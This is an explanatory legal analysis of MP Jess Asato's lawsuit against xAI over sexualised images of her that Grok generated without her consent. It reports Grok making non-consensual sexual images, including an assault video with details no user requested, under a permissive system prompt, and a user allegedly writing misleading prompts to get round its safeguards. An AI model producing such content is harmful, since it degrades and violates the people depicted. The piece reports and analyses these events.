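# Jess Asato's lawsuit against xAI over Grok images: the claims and the court order she seeks

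## The Grok images of January 2026 and the course of the lawsuit

Jess Asato is the Labour Member of Parliament for Lowestoft. In June 2026 she sued xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, in the High Court in London over sexualised images of her that users had made without her consent in January with Grok, the company's chatbot. They include pictures of her in a bikini and a video that, according to her office, shows her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault" (Claims Journal, *British Lawmaker Sues Musk’s xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images*, 2026). She alleges misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. She wants damages and a court order forcing xAI to make Grok unable to produce manipulated images of her. xAI denies liability and says she is not entitled to the order. No court has tried her allegations, and as of late November 2026 there were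 no reports that a judge had made the order.

Asato is seeking a remedy against xAI through a civil claim, so a win would not convict the company of a crime. Her claim is separate from the inquiry that Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened in January. Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reported that Ofcom is examining whether X, the social network on which the images appeared, met its duties under the Online Safety Act.

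### How users obtained an image

Grok is a chatbot that also makes and edits pictures and video. It has its own website and app, but the outcry of January 2026 was about its use on X (formerly Twitter), where it has a public account, @grok. A user could tag the account under somebody's photograph and type what should change, which took no skill or separate software. Many users asked it to remove the clothes from pictures of women and children, and it posted the results publicly, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Fortune (2026) found that the source pictures could come straight from other people's profiles.

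Grok turns a request into a picture in several steps that the user doesn't see. The developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives with every request. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), Asato's lawyers allege that Grok's system prompt contained the words "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and "assume good intent". The system may also expand or reword the request before making an image, which is known as prompt rewriting. In Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), Asato says xAI admits that this happened, and that the rewriting added graphic details of its own. An image model then generates a new picture from the text and, for an edit, from the original photograph. Finally, the picture is posted publicly.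 Because the user supplies the request and the company controls most of the rest, the two sides can describe the same picture as the user's work or as xAI's.

The process became easier still around 29 December 2025, when Musk announced a feature that let X users edit any image on the platform with one click. Two days later he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images from the @grok account in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a fourteenfold rise. The one-click button was already available for two days of the earlier period, so it probably does not explain the rise alone. Publicity, much of it from Musk, seems to have contributed too.

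### The estimate of three million

The most quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on X, and an appeal was still pending in January after a court dismissed the case. The Center is therefore not a neutral party, but its report describes the method in enough detail to judge. The researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712 images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of people who looked like children, which the researchers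 checked by hand and which scale up to about 23,000.

Because the sample is so large, sampling error in the main figure is small, about 30,000 images either way. The classifier could add more error. The Center reports that it has an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that are sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the classifier flags. With that score, it could overcount or undercount by about a tenth, so if it did as well on this sample, the true total is between 2.7 and 3.3 million. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images, and sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

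A bigger difficulty is that the Center's figure of three million sexualised images does not measure consent. It covers any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and sexual fluids. The researchers did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so they could not separate edited photographs of real people from invented figures, or say who had consented. More than 100 campaigners and organisations overlooked this in June when they backed Asato with a joint statement, quoted by Computer Weekly, that describes the three million as "non-consensual sexualised images of women and children". The total also includes images of men.

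Two other counts lend some support to the estimated scale. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January and checked a selection by hand. They put the share of sexualised images of women at 41% or more, which implies at least 1.8 million over nine days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported on a separate set of over 20,000 images, of which 53% showed people in minimal attire. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women, so the share for women was roughly 43% of the whole set. The categories differ a little, but the two results for women are close. The finding that Grok produced sexualised images of women by the million looks secure, but nobody has established how many showed real women who had not consented.

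None of the pictures of Asato can be in the Center's sample, which stops on 8 January. Hers came afterwards.

### The images of Asato and xAI's first restrictions

On 6 January Asato wrote on X that using AI to strip women without their consent was "sexual assault designed to degrade and humiliate", JURIST reported. On 9 January the company limited the image feature on X to paying users. (Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, possibly because of the time difference between California and Britain.) Around 11 January users began asking Grok for images of Asato herself. On 12 January she posted that she had not consented and called it "digital sexual abuse".

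According to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), Asato has since said that some pictures put her in a bikini and exaggerated her breasts, others added a swastika or a hammer and sickle, and one group showed her in a kitchen, pregnant with quintuplets. In the video, which contains no nudity, men surround her, chloroform her and lift her skirt. Her lawyers say that its maker started from a television interview she had given, and that Grok added elements no user had asked for, such as her clothes being pulled up.

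*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes a second, stricter set of limits that followed on 14 January. The @grok account would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Separately, Grok would stop users generating images of real people in bikinis or similar clothing, but only where such images are illegal. When Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January, the restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

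The pictures of Asato began to appear after the company had limited the feature to paying customers but before it told the @grok account to refuse such edits. The payment requirement plainly did not protect her. Whoever made the images was presumably a paying customer, unless they used the Grok app or website and posted the results on X themselves. Her experience cannot show whether the refusals work, because the company introduced them after the images that started the case. Evidence of that has to come from later tests, such as one in early February in which Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people who had not consented.

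Asato says that she and others reported the material to X, which repeatedly rejected the complaints and acted only after a lawyer wrote to it. In June her solicitor, Ravi Naik of the law firm AWO, said his firm had secured the removal of the offending images. In its defence, xAI says it removed the material that broke its terms, including the video, but let other images stay up. Naik and xAI may be referring to different sets of images, so it is unclear whether all the material has gone. The court will need to settle this, since Asato also asks for the deletion of every copy.

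### Who the defendant is

Asato sued X.AI LLC, a company in Palo Alto, California. Offlimits (2026), a Dutch foundation that summoned the same company before an Amsterdam court in February, describes it as trading under the name Grok. The company merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February and became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. On 4 October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. In the defence, written later that month, its lawyers called it SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. All these names refer to one business, and "xAI", its name when the images appeared, is still the simplest.

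xAI's place in Musk's group has also changed. In January xAI made Grok and owned X, the network that carried the pictures. By June xAI was a subsidiary of SpaceX, which also owned X. A parent company and its subsidiary are separate legal persons, so a claimant has to choose whom to sue. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX over Grok images in November. Asato sued xAI, the company that built Grok. That choice fits her argument that the fault lies in how xAI designed the model.

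### From the claim to the defence

Asato filed her claim on Wednesday 3 June 2026 and announced it the same day. According to ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026), she told reporters she wanted to set a precedent that companies can be liable for how they design their AI systems, and hoped others would join her. A week later the law firm Slaughter and May wrote that it was believed to be the first claim in the English High Court about non-consensual intimate deepfakes (realistic fake images of a real person). The claim documents were not yet available, so for some weeks outsiders knew of the case only through her side's statements.

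That changed on 28 July, when the press reported on her particulars of claim, the document that sets out a claimant's factual allegations, legal grounds and the remedies sought. The case, number KB-2026-002373, is in the Media and Communications List of the King's Bench Division, the part of the High Court that hears most privacy and libel disputes. Much of the case depends on two terms from data protection law. Personal data means information relating to an identifiable living person, and usually includes an ordinary photograph of someone's face. The controller is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process such data, and it has the main legal duties. Asato says xAI is the controller both for the way it designed, trained and instructed Grok and for the images it published.

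The particulars also ask for a compliance order under the Data Protection Act 2018, which would require "effective and permanent technical measures" from xAI. This is similar to an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, which a judge can enforce by punishing disobedience as contempt of court. JURIST described the request as new, filed in July. The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) said that it built on the June claim, which seems the better reading. AWO had already listed an order to stop "all further illegality" among the remedies in June, so the July document probably gave precise terms to something she had sought from the start. A claimant who needs protection at once can apply for an interim injunction, which a judge may grant before any trial. Nobody has reported that Asato applied for one, and an order she seeks only as a final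 remedy would have to wait until she had proved her case.

xAI's defence, its written answer to the particulars, bears the date 29 October, and Reuters reported on it on 20 November. In outline, xAI argues that reasonable viewers would see the images still online as obvious fictions, which cannot breach her privacy, and that it did not decide what users typed. Asato replied the day before the report appeared that the company "wants to have it both ways".

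In July the court had set no hearing date. By late November 2026 there was still no report of a hearing or a ruling.

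## Asato's case: privacy and data protection

Asato is suing for misuse of private information and under data protection law, both of which let individuals bring claims. Neither was made with image generators in mind, and Slaughter and May (2026) pointed out that both were untested on the output of generative AI. She is not suing under the Online Safety Act, although Parliament wrote it to deal with harmful material on the internet. Ofcom can fine platforms under the Act, but victims have no right to redress under it, as one of her solicitors explained in Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case*. According to *X marks the spot*, a briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, companies that build generative AI tools were also in a "regulatory grey zone" under the Act.

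### The images and the system prompt

*xAI liable for enabling Grok's deepfake sexualized images, UK lawsuit argues* (Howse, 2026) reports Asato's central allegation that xAI is liable because the design of Grok's underlying model enabled it to generate such images. The most serious of them is a video made from her television interview. Asato has said that much of the material was not "nudified" and that the wrong was the lack of consent, Tech Times UK reported.

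Her most important factual allegation may be that the video contains details no user requested. xAI can present the video as the user's work if Grok only carried out a request, but that is much harder to argue for a detail the user never mentioned. A video generator has to invent whatever the request leaves open, so an unrequested detail does not prove that anyone at xAI wanted a sexual one, but it does suggest that the system itself contributed to the content. If xAI has kept its records, the court can test this by comparing the user's request with the rewritten request and the finished video.

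Her lawyers also rely on Grok's system prompt. Besides the lines that removed restrictions on adult content and told Grok to assume good intent, they cite one that lifted restrictions on "fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes", GDN Online reported. But the prompt also told Grok not to help users "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity".

Asato argues that the permissive lines left that prohibition with little effect. A model instructed to assume good intent will rarely classify a user as clearly attempting a crime, and it may treat a request for an assault scene as fiction. Her lawyers say that Grok therefore processed requests other chatbots would refuse. xAI could answer that none of the quoted lines mentions real people, and that a developer may reasonably let a novelist write about sex and violence. But none of those lines instructs Grok to treat a photograph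 of a real woman differently from an invented character. The court would need to see the whole prompt to know whether another line did. It would also need to know whether the same instructions also governed the image tools.

According to JURIST, the particulars also allege that xAI weakened earlier safety filters and, from around 9 January, moved a "spicy mode" behind a paid subscription. The filter allegation could do xAI more harm than the prompt, because a company that removes a safeguard evidently knew how to build one. The allegation has some outside support. Computer Weekly, citing CNN, reported that Musk asked staff in 2025 to loosen Grok's restrictions because he was unhappy about "over-censoring", and that three members of the safety team left soon afterwards. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is suing over his dismissal, says he repeatedly complained that the company neglected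 safety. Kim left in September 2025, before the one-click editing button existed, so his evidence is more relevant to the company's attitude than to how it built that feature. Asato would still have to prove which filters xAI changed and when.

### Complaints and removals

Asato's side reported 21 posts in February and received a refusal in March. Two videos were later removed, but six posts were still online in late July.

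This is hard to reconcile with Naik's statement in June, reported by Computer Weekly, that the images had already gone. Naik may have meant only the worst material, chiefly the videos, or some posts may have come down and other copies surfaced afterwards. Audibert, Naik's colleague, has said that it "often takes a few rounds of correspondence to get everything fully removed". The removal was not complete by late July, and the June statement made it sound more complete than it was.

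xAI's defence points the same way, since its lawyers say that the company itself allowed some images to remain, as Claims Journal reported. That wording may help Asato. A user chose to ask for each picture, but the decision to leave a picture up after a complaint belongs to whoever runs the service. By describing the decision as its own, xAI also makes it harder to argue that complaints were purely a matter for X.

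Other people seem to have had similar trouble. In June, AWO set up a takedown service for people whose pictures Grok users had altered, and Audibert says it has received a "substantial number" of inquiries. People who contact a law firm are likely to be those whose own reports failed, so the inquiries can't be used to estimate how often X rejects complaints.

### Misuse of private information

A claim for misuse of private information has two stages. The claimant must first show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. The court judges this objectively, considering factors such as who she is, what the information concerns, how the defendant obtained it and how publication affected her. If she shows this, the court weighs her right to a private life against the publisher's freedom of expression. Asato has to prove that xAI used or disclosed her private information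 without sufficient justification. She does not have to prove that it was careless, so Computer Weekly's description of this wrong as "akin to negligence" is misleading.

Disclosure looks like the easiest part for Asato to prove. The @grok account posted its pictures publicly, and she says xAI admits that it controls the account. She is also well placed at the balancing stage, at least for the worst material. A court might protect a picture of a politician with a hammer and sickle as crude political comment, but it is difficult to see how a video of men assaulting Asato could contribute to public debate.

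The harder question is whether Asato can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in something that never happened. Audibert answers that an image "made to look exactly like you", whose purpose is to degrade or harm you, is a misuse of your private information. Moosavian (2026), in *How misuse of private information can protect the targets*, argues that judges could develop the law incrementally to protect people from these deepfakes. This is encouraging for Asato, although Moosavian also concedes that the law needs some development.

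Misuse of private information also requires a positive act, the High Court held in Warren v DSG Retail (2021), so a retailer that failed to keep hackers out of its systems had not itself misused its customers' information. Posting a picture is a positive act, but failing to build a filter probably doesn't count as one on its own. This limit helps to explain the rest of her claim.

### The five articles of the UK GDPR

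Data protection law is better suited to a complaint about design, because it requires a controller to take precautions as well as to avoid causing harm. Asato relies on Articles 5, 6, 9, 21 and 25 of the UK GDPR. Published accounts of her particulars do not match each article to an alleged fact, so some of the matching here is inference. All five articles apply only if xAI was the controller when Grok handled her data.

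On 3 February, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), announced formal investigations into the same events. They cover X.AI LLC, the company Asato is suing, and X Internet Unlimited Company. The decision to investigate shows that the regulator thought data protection law could apply to Grok's images, but it doesn't prove a breach.

Under the general principles in **Article 5**, a controller must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, keep it accurate where necessary, and use no more of it than the purpose requires. Fairness is the easiest of these principles to apply to Asato's case. Someone who gives a television interview expects people to watch it, quote it and perhaps mock it, but does not expect a company's software to turn it into a scene of sexual assault.

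Accuracy is a less obvious fit, though false information about a person can still be personal data. In Aven v Orbis (2020), the High Court awarded two businessmen £18,000 each after a private intelligence firm recorded inaccurate allegations about them. A fabricated picture of Asato is inaccurate by nature, but xAI says sensible viewers would recognise the remaining images as fiction. If so, nobody has learned anything false about her from them, although they may still humiliate her.

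Article 6 requires a legal ground for each use of personal data. Consent is one ground, and Asato said publicly on 12 January that she had not given it. The most plausible alternative is "legitimate interests". To rely on it, a controller must have a genuine interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the person's own interests do not outweigh it. The court could reach different answers for different activities. A developer can seriously argue that training a general model meets this test, but not that turning an interview into an assault scene does. On 15 January, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada began examining the similar question of whether xAI and X Corp. had valid consent to use people's information for explicit deepfakes.

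**Article 9** gives extra protection to sensitive information, including data about a person's sex life, health or political opinions. It forbids processing such data unless a narrow exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests are not an exception. Article 9 would be very useful to Asato, but it is probably the hardest article for her to invoke. An invented sexual scene reveals nothing about her actual sex life, so she would have to persuade the court that data can "concern" someone's sex life by depicting it falsely. The use of her face is not enough by itself, because an ordinary photograph counts as sensitive biometric data only when somebody processes it by technical means that allow identification.

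**Article 21** lets a person object, for reasons connected with her own situation, when a controller relies on legitimate interests. The controller then has to stop processing her data unless it has compelling grounds to continue or needs the data for legal claims. Asato's post of 12 January might count as an objection, but xAI could say that a public remark was not addressed to it. The complaints about 21 posts are stronger evidence because they identified the material. If those complaints amounted to objections, xAI needed a compelling reason to keep the remaining images online, and the images' compliance with its own terms hardly seems to be one.

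**Article 25** is the most central to her case. A controller must build the data protection principles into a system both when deciding how it will work and while operating it. How much the controller must do depends on the state of the art, the cost, and the risk to people. The system prompt is direct evidence because it records the instructions xAI gave Grok. If rival chatbots refused similar requests, then refusal was technically possible and presumably affordable. But the duty is to take appropriate measures, and no filter stops everything, so proof that Grok made unlawful images would not be enough without proof that xAI's precautions fell short.

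Article 25 also requires that personal data not become available, by default, to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. When a user tagged @grok under a photograph, the altered picture appeared in public and the woman in it had no say. xAI might reply that the user intervened by making the request in public. That reading would defeat much of the rule's purpose, because it would let a stranger give up her protection.

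### Why the claim covers design and training

Asato's claim covers xAI's design choices as well as the finished images. The company chose the system prompt, the filters and the public posting before any user typed her name, and Naik has called the outcome "a choice, not a glitch". If those choices were themselves unlawful, it matters less who thought of each image. Suing over the images alone would have been simpler, but it would have made it easier for xAI to blame the users.

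The wider claim, that Grok's design is unlawful, would also give the court a reason to make xAI change how Grok works, which is the order Asato most wants. If only the existing images are unlawful, the court might order xAI only to delete them.

Her argument about training is a weaker explanation of the harm. If xAI used photographs of her to train Grok, it needed a legal ground, whether or not anyone later made a sexual image of her. Asato says the company admits that it "pulled images from across the internet", though this could refer to training or to pictures that Grok fetched when someone asked for an edit. Even if xAI broke the law by training on her photographs, that may not have caused the video. Its maker started with footage of Asato, and an image model can alter a face that was never in its training data. Grok presumably learned to depict bodies and clothing mostly from pictures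 of other people. The training argument therefore supports her demand that xAI stop training on her data better than it supports damages for the video.

xAI holds much of the relevant evidence. Audibert says Asato's team has "very limited information" about how Grok works. Before a trial, English courts normally require each side to disclose relevant documents, including some that harm its own case. Records of how xAI tested Grok and why it changed any filters could matter more than the few lines of the system prompt that are public now.

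### The criminal offences

The particulars also refer to criminal law, including section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. That section makes it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the image is fake. Parliament added it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but it took effect only in February 2026, after users had made the January images of Asato. Criminal offences do not normally apply to earlier conduct, so she cannot use the section to show that making those images was a crime.

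The offence can still help Asato. Parliament had approved it in 2025, so by January it had already recognised that making such images is a serious wrong. A judge could take that into account when deciding what privacy a person may reasonably expect. The offence also supports an order about future images. A user who asks Grok for an intimate image of Asato today may be committing a crime, so an order against those images would take away little that users are free to do. The offence offers much less support for the rest of her proposed order, which covers manipulated images generally. A picture of her pregnant in a kitchen may be offensive but is unlikely to be an intimate image in the criminal sense.

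An older offence, section 66B, fits the dates better. It has been in force since January 2024 and covers sharing an intimate image, including a deepfake, without consent. Grok's results appeared publicly on X. But the image still has to show the person in an intimate state, which broadly means exposed or engaged in something sexual. The bikini pictures may fall outside this, and the video is arguable because it implies a sexual assault without nudity. The offence also requires an intention to share, and it is unclear how a court would apply that to a company whose software posts pictures automatically.

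According to Slaughter and May, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since made it an offence for a company or its officers to "make, adapt, supply or offer to supply" something for use as a generator of intimate images. The offence applies to conduct abroad and carries up to three years in prison. The firm gave 29 June as the starting date, more than five months after the images and almost four weeks after Asato filed her claim. In any case, Computer Weekly describes the offence as covering tools "specifically designed" to make fake sexualised images, which fits a nudification app much better than a general chatbot like Grok.

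The first conviction for creating such images, in June 2026, shows the difficulty of relying on prosecutions of users. The offender was discovered because his phone had monitoring software on it after an earlier conviction. Most people who make these images have no such software, and a claim against the developer does not depend on finding them.

### The money

Asato seeks a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully, damages for misuse of private information, and compensation under Article 82 of the UK GDPR. Article 82 covers harm caused by a breach of data protection law, and under the Data Protection Act 2018 that harm includes distress. She cannot recover twice for the same distress, even if she wins on both grounds.

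The two grounds differ in what they compensate. In Lloyd v Google (2021), the Supreme Court held that claimants under the previous data protection law had to prove financial loss or distress, and that losing control of their data was not enough. English courts have, however, awarded damages for loss of control in cases of misuse of private information. The difference should not matter much to Asato, who has good evidence of distress, but it could matter to someone who discovered an image only after it was gone.

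She also wants aggravated damages, which compensate a claimant for additional hurt caused by the defendant's behaviour. The refusal to remove the reported posts is an obvious basis for them. Reports of her claim do not mention exemplary damages, a separate category that English law uses to punish defendants.

FGX v Gaunt (2023) gives some idea of the scale of damages. A man secretly filmed his partner naked and put the images on a pornographic website. The High Court awarded her about £97,000, of which £60,000 was for the injury and the rest for financial losses such as the cost of treatment. Those images were real and the claimant had developed post-traumatic stress disorder, whereas the images of Asato are fabricated and there are no reports that she claims a psychiatric injury. The Standard's *UK MP sues Musk's xAI over fake sexualised images* reports that she told Parliament in January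 that AI had "stripped" her into a bikini, but that this was "much less than many victims have suffered". xAI might also quote that remark, but it was about the bikini picture, and the video is considerably worse.

If she wins on both grounds, the award seems most likely to be in the tens of thousands of pounds, but below the £60,000 awarded in FGX. The £18,000 awards in Aven v Orbis suggest that success on data protection alone would bring less. Either sum would be minor for a company of xAI's size. The financial risk comes from the number of people who might bring similar claims, and Slaughter and May saw signs that such claims were "waiting in the wings". Lloyd v Google makes it difficult to bring one claim on behalf of everyone affected, so most would have to come forward and prove their own distress.

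## xAI's case: a tool that users control

xAI denies that it breached Asato's privacy or her data protection rights. Press reports quote only two short passages from its defence of 29 October and summarise the rest, but that is enough to follow the main argument.

### The defence of 29 October

xAI's lawyers say the company removed the images of Asato that broke its terms, including the assault video, Claims Journal reported. This does not defeat a claim for damages, because people could watch the video before it came down. But it helps xAI present itself as a company that enforces its rules, and the court would mostly be considering milder pictures when it decides what still needs to stop.

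xAI says that "reasonable and sensible persons" would understand those milder pictures to be "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible". Asato therefore has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, it argues. This is most persuasive for an image such as the one of her in a kitchen, pregnant with quintuplets, if that is among the pictures xAI left up. Nobody who sees it learns anything about her life. If the court agrees, her privacy claim over those images fails at the first stage, and xAI never has to justify publishing them. The reported wording covers only the images that stayed online, so it is unclear whether xAI says the same about the video.

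On data protection, xAI argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It probably chose the word "determine" deliberately, because the UK GDPR defines a controller as whoever "determines the purposes and means" of processing. xAI can point out that a user chose Asato, the photograph and what to do to her, and that nobody at the company knew of the request beforehand. Claims Journal presents the argument about prompts as one of xAI's reasons for denying a data protection breach, so the defence probably contains others.

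xAI also says that Asato is not entitled to the order she wants. If it broke no law, that follows automatically. It may have further reasons, such as the restrictions it introduced in January, but the press has not reported any.

The reports do not mention some arguments that an American technology company might be expected to make, such as that the English court has no jurisdiction. A foreign defendant normally has to raise that objection before it files a defence, so xAI has probably accepted that the High Court can hear the case. It could still argue that UK data protection law does not apply to work it does in California.

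xAI is also not reported to have raised a hosting defence, which can protect a company from damages for unlawful material that its users supplied and that it did not know about. That defence would suit X better than xAI, because Grok produced the pictures, even though users supplied the requests and some of the photographs. Asato's side had also reported 21 posts.

It is more surprising that xAI makes no free speech argument, since Musk has called the Online Safety Act a threat to free speech, as The Next Web noted. xAI may not need one yet, because freedom of expression matters only at the second stage of a privacy claim, and xAI says Asato's claim fails at the first. It is also not known which of her factual allegations xAI disputes, and whether they include the important one that it weakened Grok's safety filters.

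### The user as the wrongdoer

xAI's point about prompts reflects a more general view that the person who asks for an unlawful image is the one who does wrong. Musk put it bluntly in January, when he wrote that users who make illegal material with Grok would face "the same consequences" as those who upload it.

The argument that users control Grok is a serious one, because Grok makes nothing until somebody asks and the user often knows things that xAI cannot. Musk asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini and replied "perfect" when he got it. The same request about someone else's photograph could humiliate that person. The user knows whose photograph it is and whether that person has agreed, but the software may have no way to tell. People can also make fake pictures with ordinary photo-editing software, and most would blame the person who made the picture before the software company.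 If courts held developers responsible for every abuse, developers would probably block many harmless requests too.

xAI has used the harmless requests in court. On 27 July, the day before the press reported on Asato's particulars, it sued Minnesota's attorney general to block a state law against AI tools that make sexual images. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026), xAI's complaint gives the example of kindergarten teachers who use Grok to make a dinosaur colouring page. The state answered that its ban has nothing to do with dinosaurs. Worries about innocent users carry even less weight against Asato, because the order she wants would protect only one person.

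Musk's comparison with uploading is less convincing. Someone who uploads a picture already has it, and the platform only stores and shows it. The video of Asato did not exist until Grok generated it. CNN also reported in January that Musk had said Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal". If Grok can refuse some requests, xAI has some control over what users get.

### The lawsuit against Terry Harwood

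xAI set out its view of users more fully when it sued one. On 14 July it filed a 12-page complaint in a federal court in Texas against Terry Wayne Harwood, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026). xAI alleges that he used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images without the subjects' knowledge, as Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, reported. It wants damages and a permanent court order against him. The case was one of the first that an AI company had brought against a user over what its own system made, and in August xAI brought another, against a photographer in Arkansas. In that case it argues that the user "bears full legal responsibility", in the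 words of gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026).

In the Harwood complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and says that Harwood "designed misleading prompts" to get past its safeguards, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). These claims are hard to reconcile, because a tool with safeguards is not entirely neutral, and if a user has to trick it, the company has kept some of the control. xAI seems to mean that it took reasonable precautions and Harwood deliberately defeated them. That argument is reasonable if the facts support it, but it would be harder to apply to Asato's case. She says that Grok was instructed to assume good intent, and there is no report that the people who made images of her had to trick it.

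xAI also describes its enforcement record. It says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects reports of child abuse images, and that these led to at least 244 arrests. That is a substantial effort, although the reports concern children and say little about how xAI treats complaints from adults such as Asato. Some of the reports may also have been less useful than the total suggests. In a separate lawsuit, a plaintiff from Wyoming says her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her aged 11. She alleges that xAI reported only the original photograph and did not respond when police asked for the generated ones, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse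 material.)

A statement xAI made in Texas could weaken its defence in London. It says that Harwood broke its ban on violating a person's privacy when he made explicit images of people without their consent. Those images were fabricated too, so xAI evidently accepts that a fake can violate somebody's privacy, at least as its own terms use the word. It can reply that Harwood's images were explicit and presumably realistic, while the remaining pictures of Asato are implausible. But its London defence would then depend on how unbelievable each picture is, not just on the fact that none of them is real.

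The second difficulty concerns the images xAI left online. xAI's terms forbid violations of privacy, so it can say those images complied with the terms only if it assumes they did not violate Asato's privacy. The court has to decide whether they did. The terms quoted in the Harwood complaint also forbid users from altering a real person's likeness to show them in a sexual context. If the bikini pictures are still online, xAI will need to explain why they did not break that rule, or show that different terms applied in January.

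Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do. But he objected to this lawsuit because xAI had made the abuse "trivially easy" and Musk had promoted the bikini pictures. His reaction suggests that someone can accept xAI's general principle and still doubt that the company deserves its protection.

### What the indemnity would do

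xAI also relies on an indemnity in its terms of service. An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. Under this one, users agree to reimburse xAI for claims, damages and reasonable legal fees connected with their use of Grok or with what it produces for them. It specifically covers privacy claims by third parties.

If a woman sued xAI over a Grok image, won £40,000, and cost the company £200,000 in legal fees, xAI could try to recover £240,000 from the user who requested the image. The woman would keep her £40,000 whether or not the user paid. The indemnity is therefore not a defence to her claim, and it has little effect until xAI has incurred a loss. Masnick saw no sign that any of Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI, so it is unclear what Harwood would currently have to reimburse.

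xAI might still find the clause useful as a deterrent, since few people would risk a bill of that size for a picture. But it would often recover little in practice. It would have to find the user, who might have little money, and a British court could refuse to enforce so broad a promise against a consumer if it thought the term unfair. There are no reports that xAI has pursued whoever made the images of Asato. The indemnity would not help it resist her order either, because a user can pay xAI's bills but cannot change how Grok works.

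A contract generally imposes duties only on the people who agreed to it. A woman who has never used Grok or X has not agreed to xAI's terms, so if a stranger uses Grok to edit her photograph, those terms cannot require her to reimburse the company or limit her right to sue.

But many victims use X, and xAI has tried to hold some of them to its terms. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the company in New York in January over Grok images of her. xAI countersued, and in August it told a Texas court that she had broken its terms by suing in New York and that the dispute belonged in Texas, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Fortune reported that St. Clair says the terms do not apply because she is suing over images other people made of her, not over her own use of the platform. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, says an X employee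 treated St. Clair's requests that Grok take the pictures down as acceptance of xAI's terms, according to *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*. If a court accepted that, victims could lose legal rights by asking Grok to remove images of them.

American courts have not settled how far such terms bind people. Plaintiffs in a proposed California class action point out that one of them opened an account in March 2009, when the terms did not yet bind users to later changes, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported that in September the judge refused to pause that case or move it to Texas. The ruling did not decide who is liable for the images.

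Asato posts on X, so xAI could conceivably try something similar against her, although there is no report that it has. The indemnity would be a poor basis for it because, even if she accepted the terms, the clause mainly covers a user's own conduct and the images that user generates. It would be strange to read the clause as making her pay xAI's costs for pictures other people made of her.

### Asato's reply

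Asato responded to the defence in a statement on 19 November. According to her, xAI admits that it built the model, that it rewrote users' requests and made them more graphic, that it gathered pictures online, and that it controls the account that posted the results. Yet the company still claims, she said, to be "a neutral bystander without legal responsibility".

This is how she characterises the defence, and Claims Journal does not quote the passages where xAI makes these admissions. "Bystander" seems to be her word. xAI's own phrase, in the Harwood complaint, was "neutral tool", which describes the software, not the company. If she has summarised the admissions accurately, they would help her a great deal, because a claimant does not normally have to prove facts the defendant has admitted.

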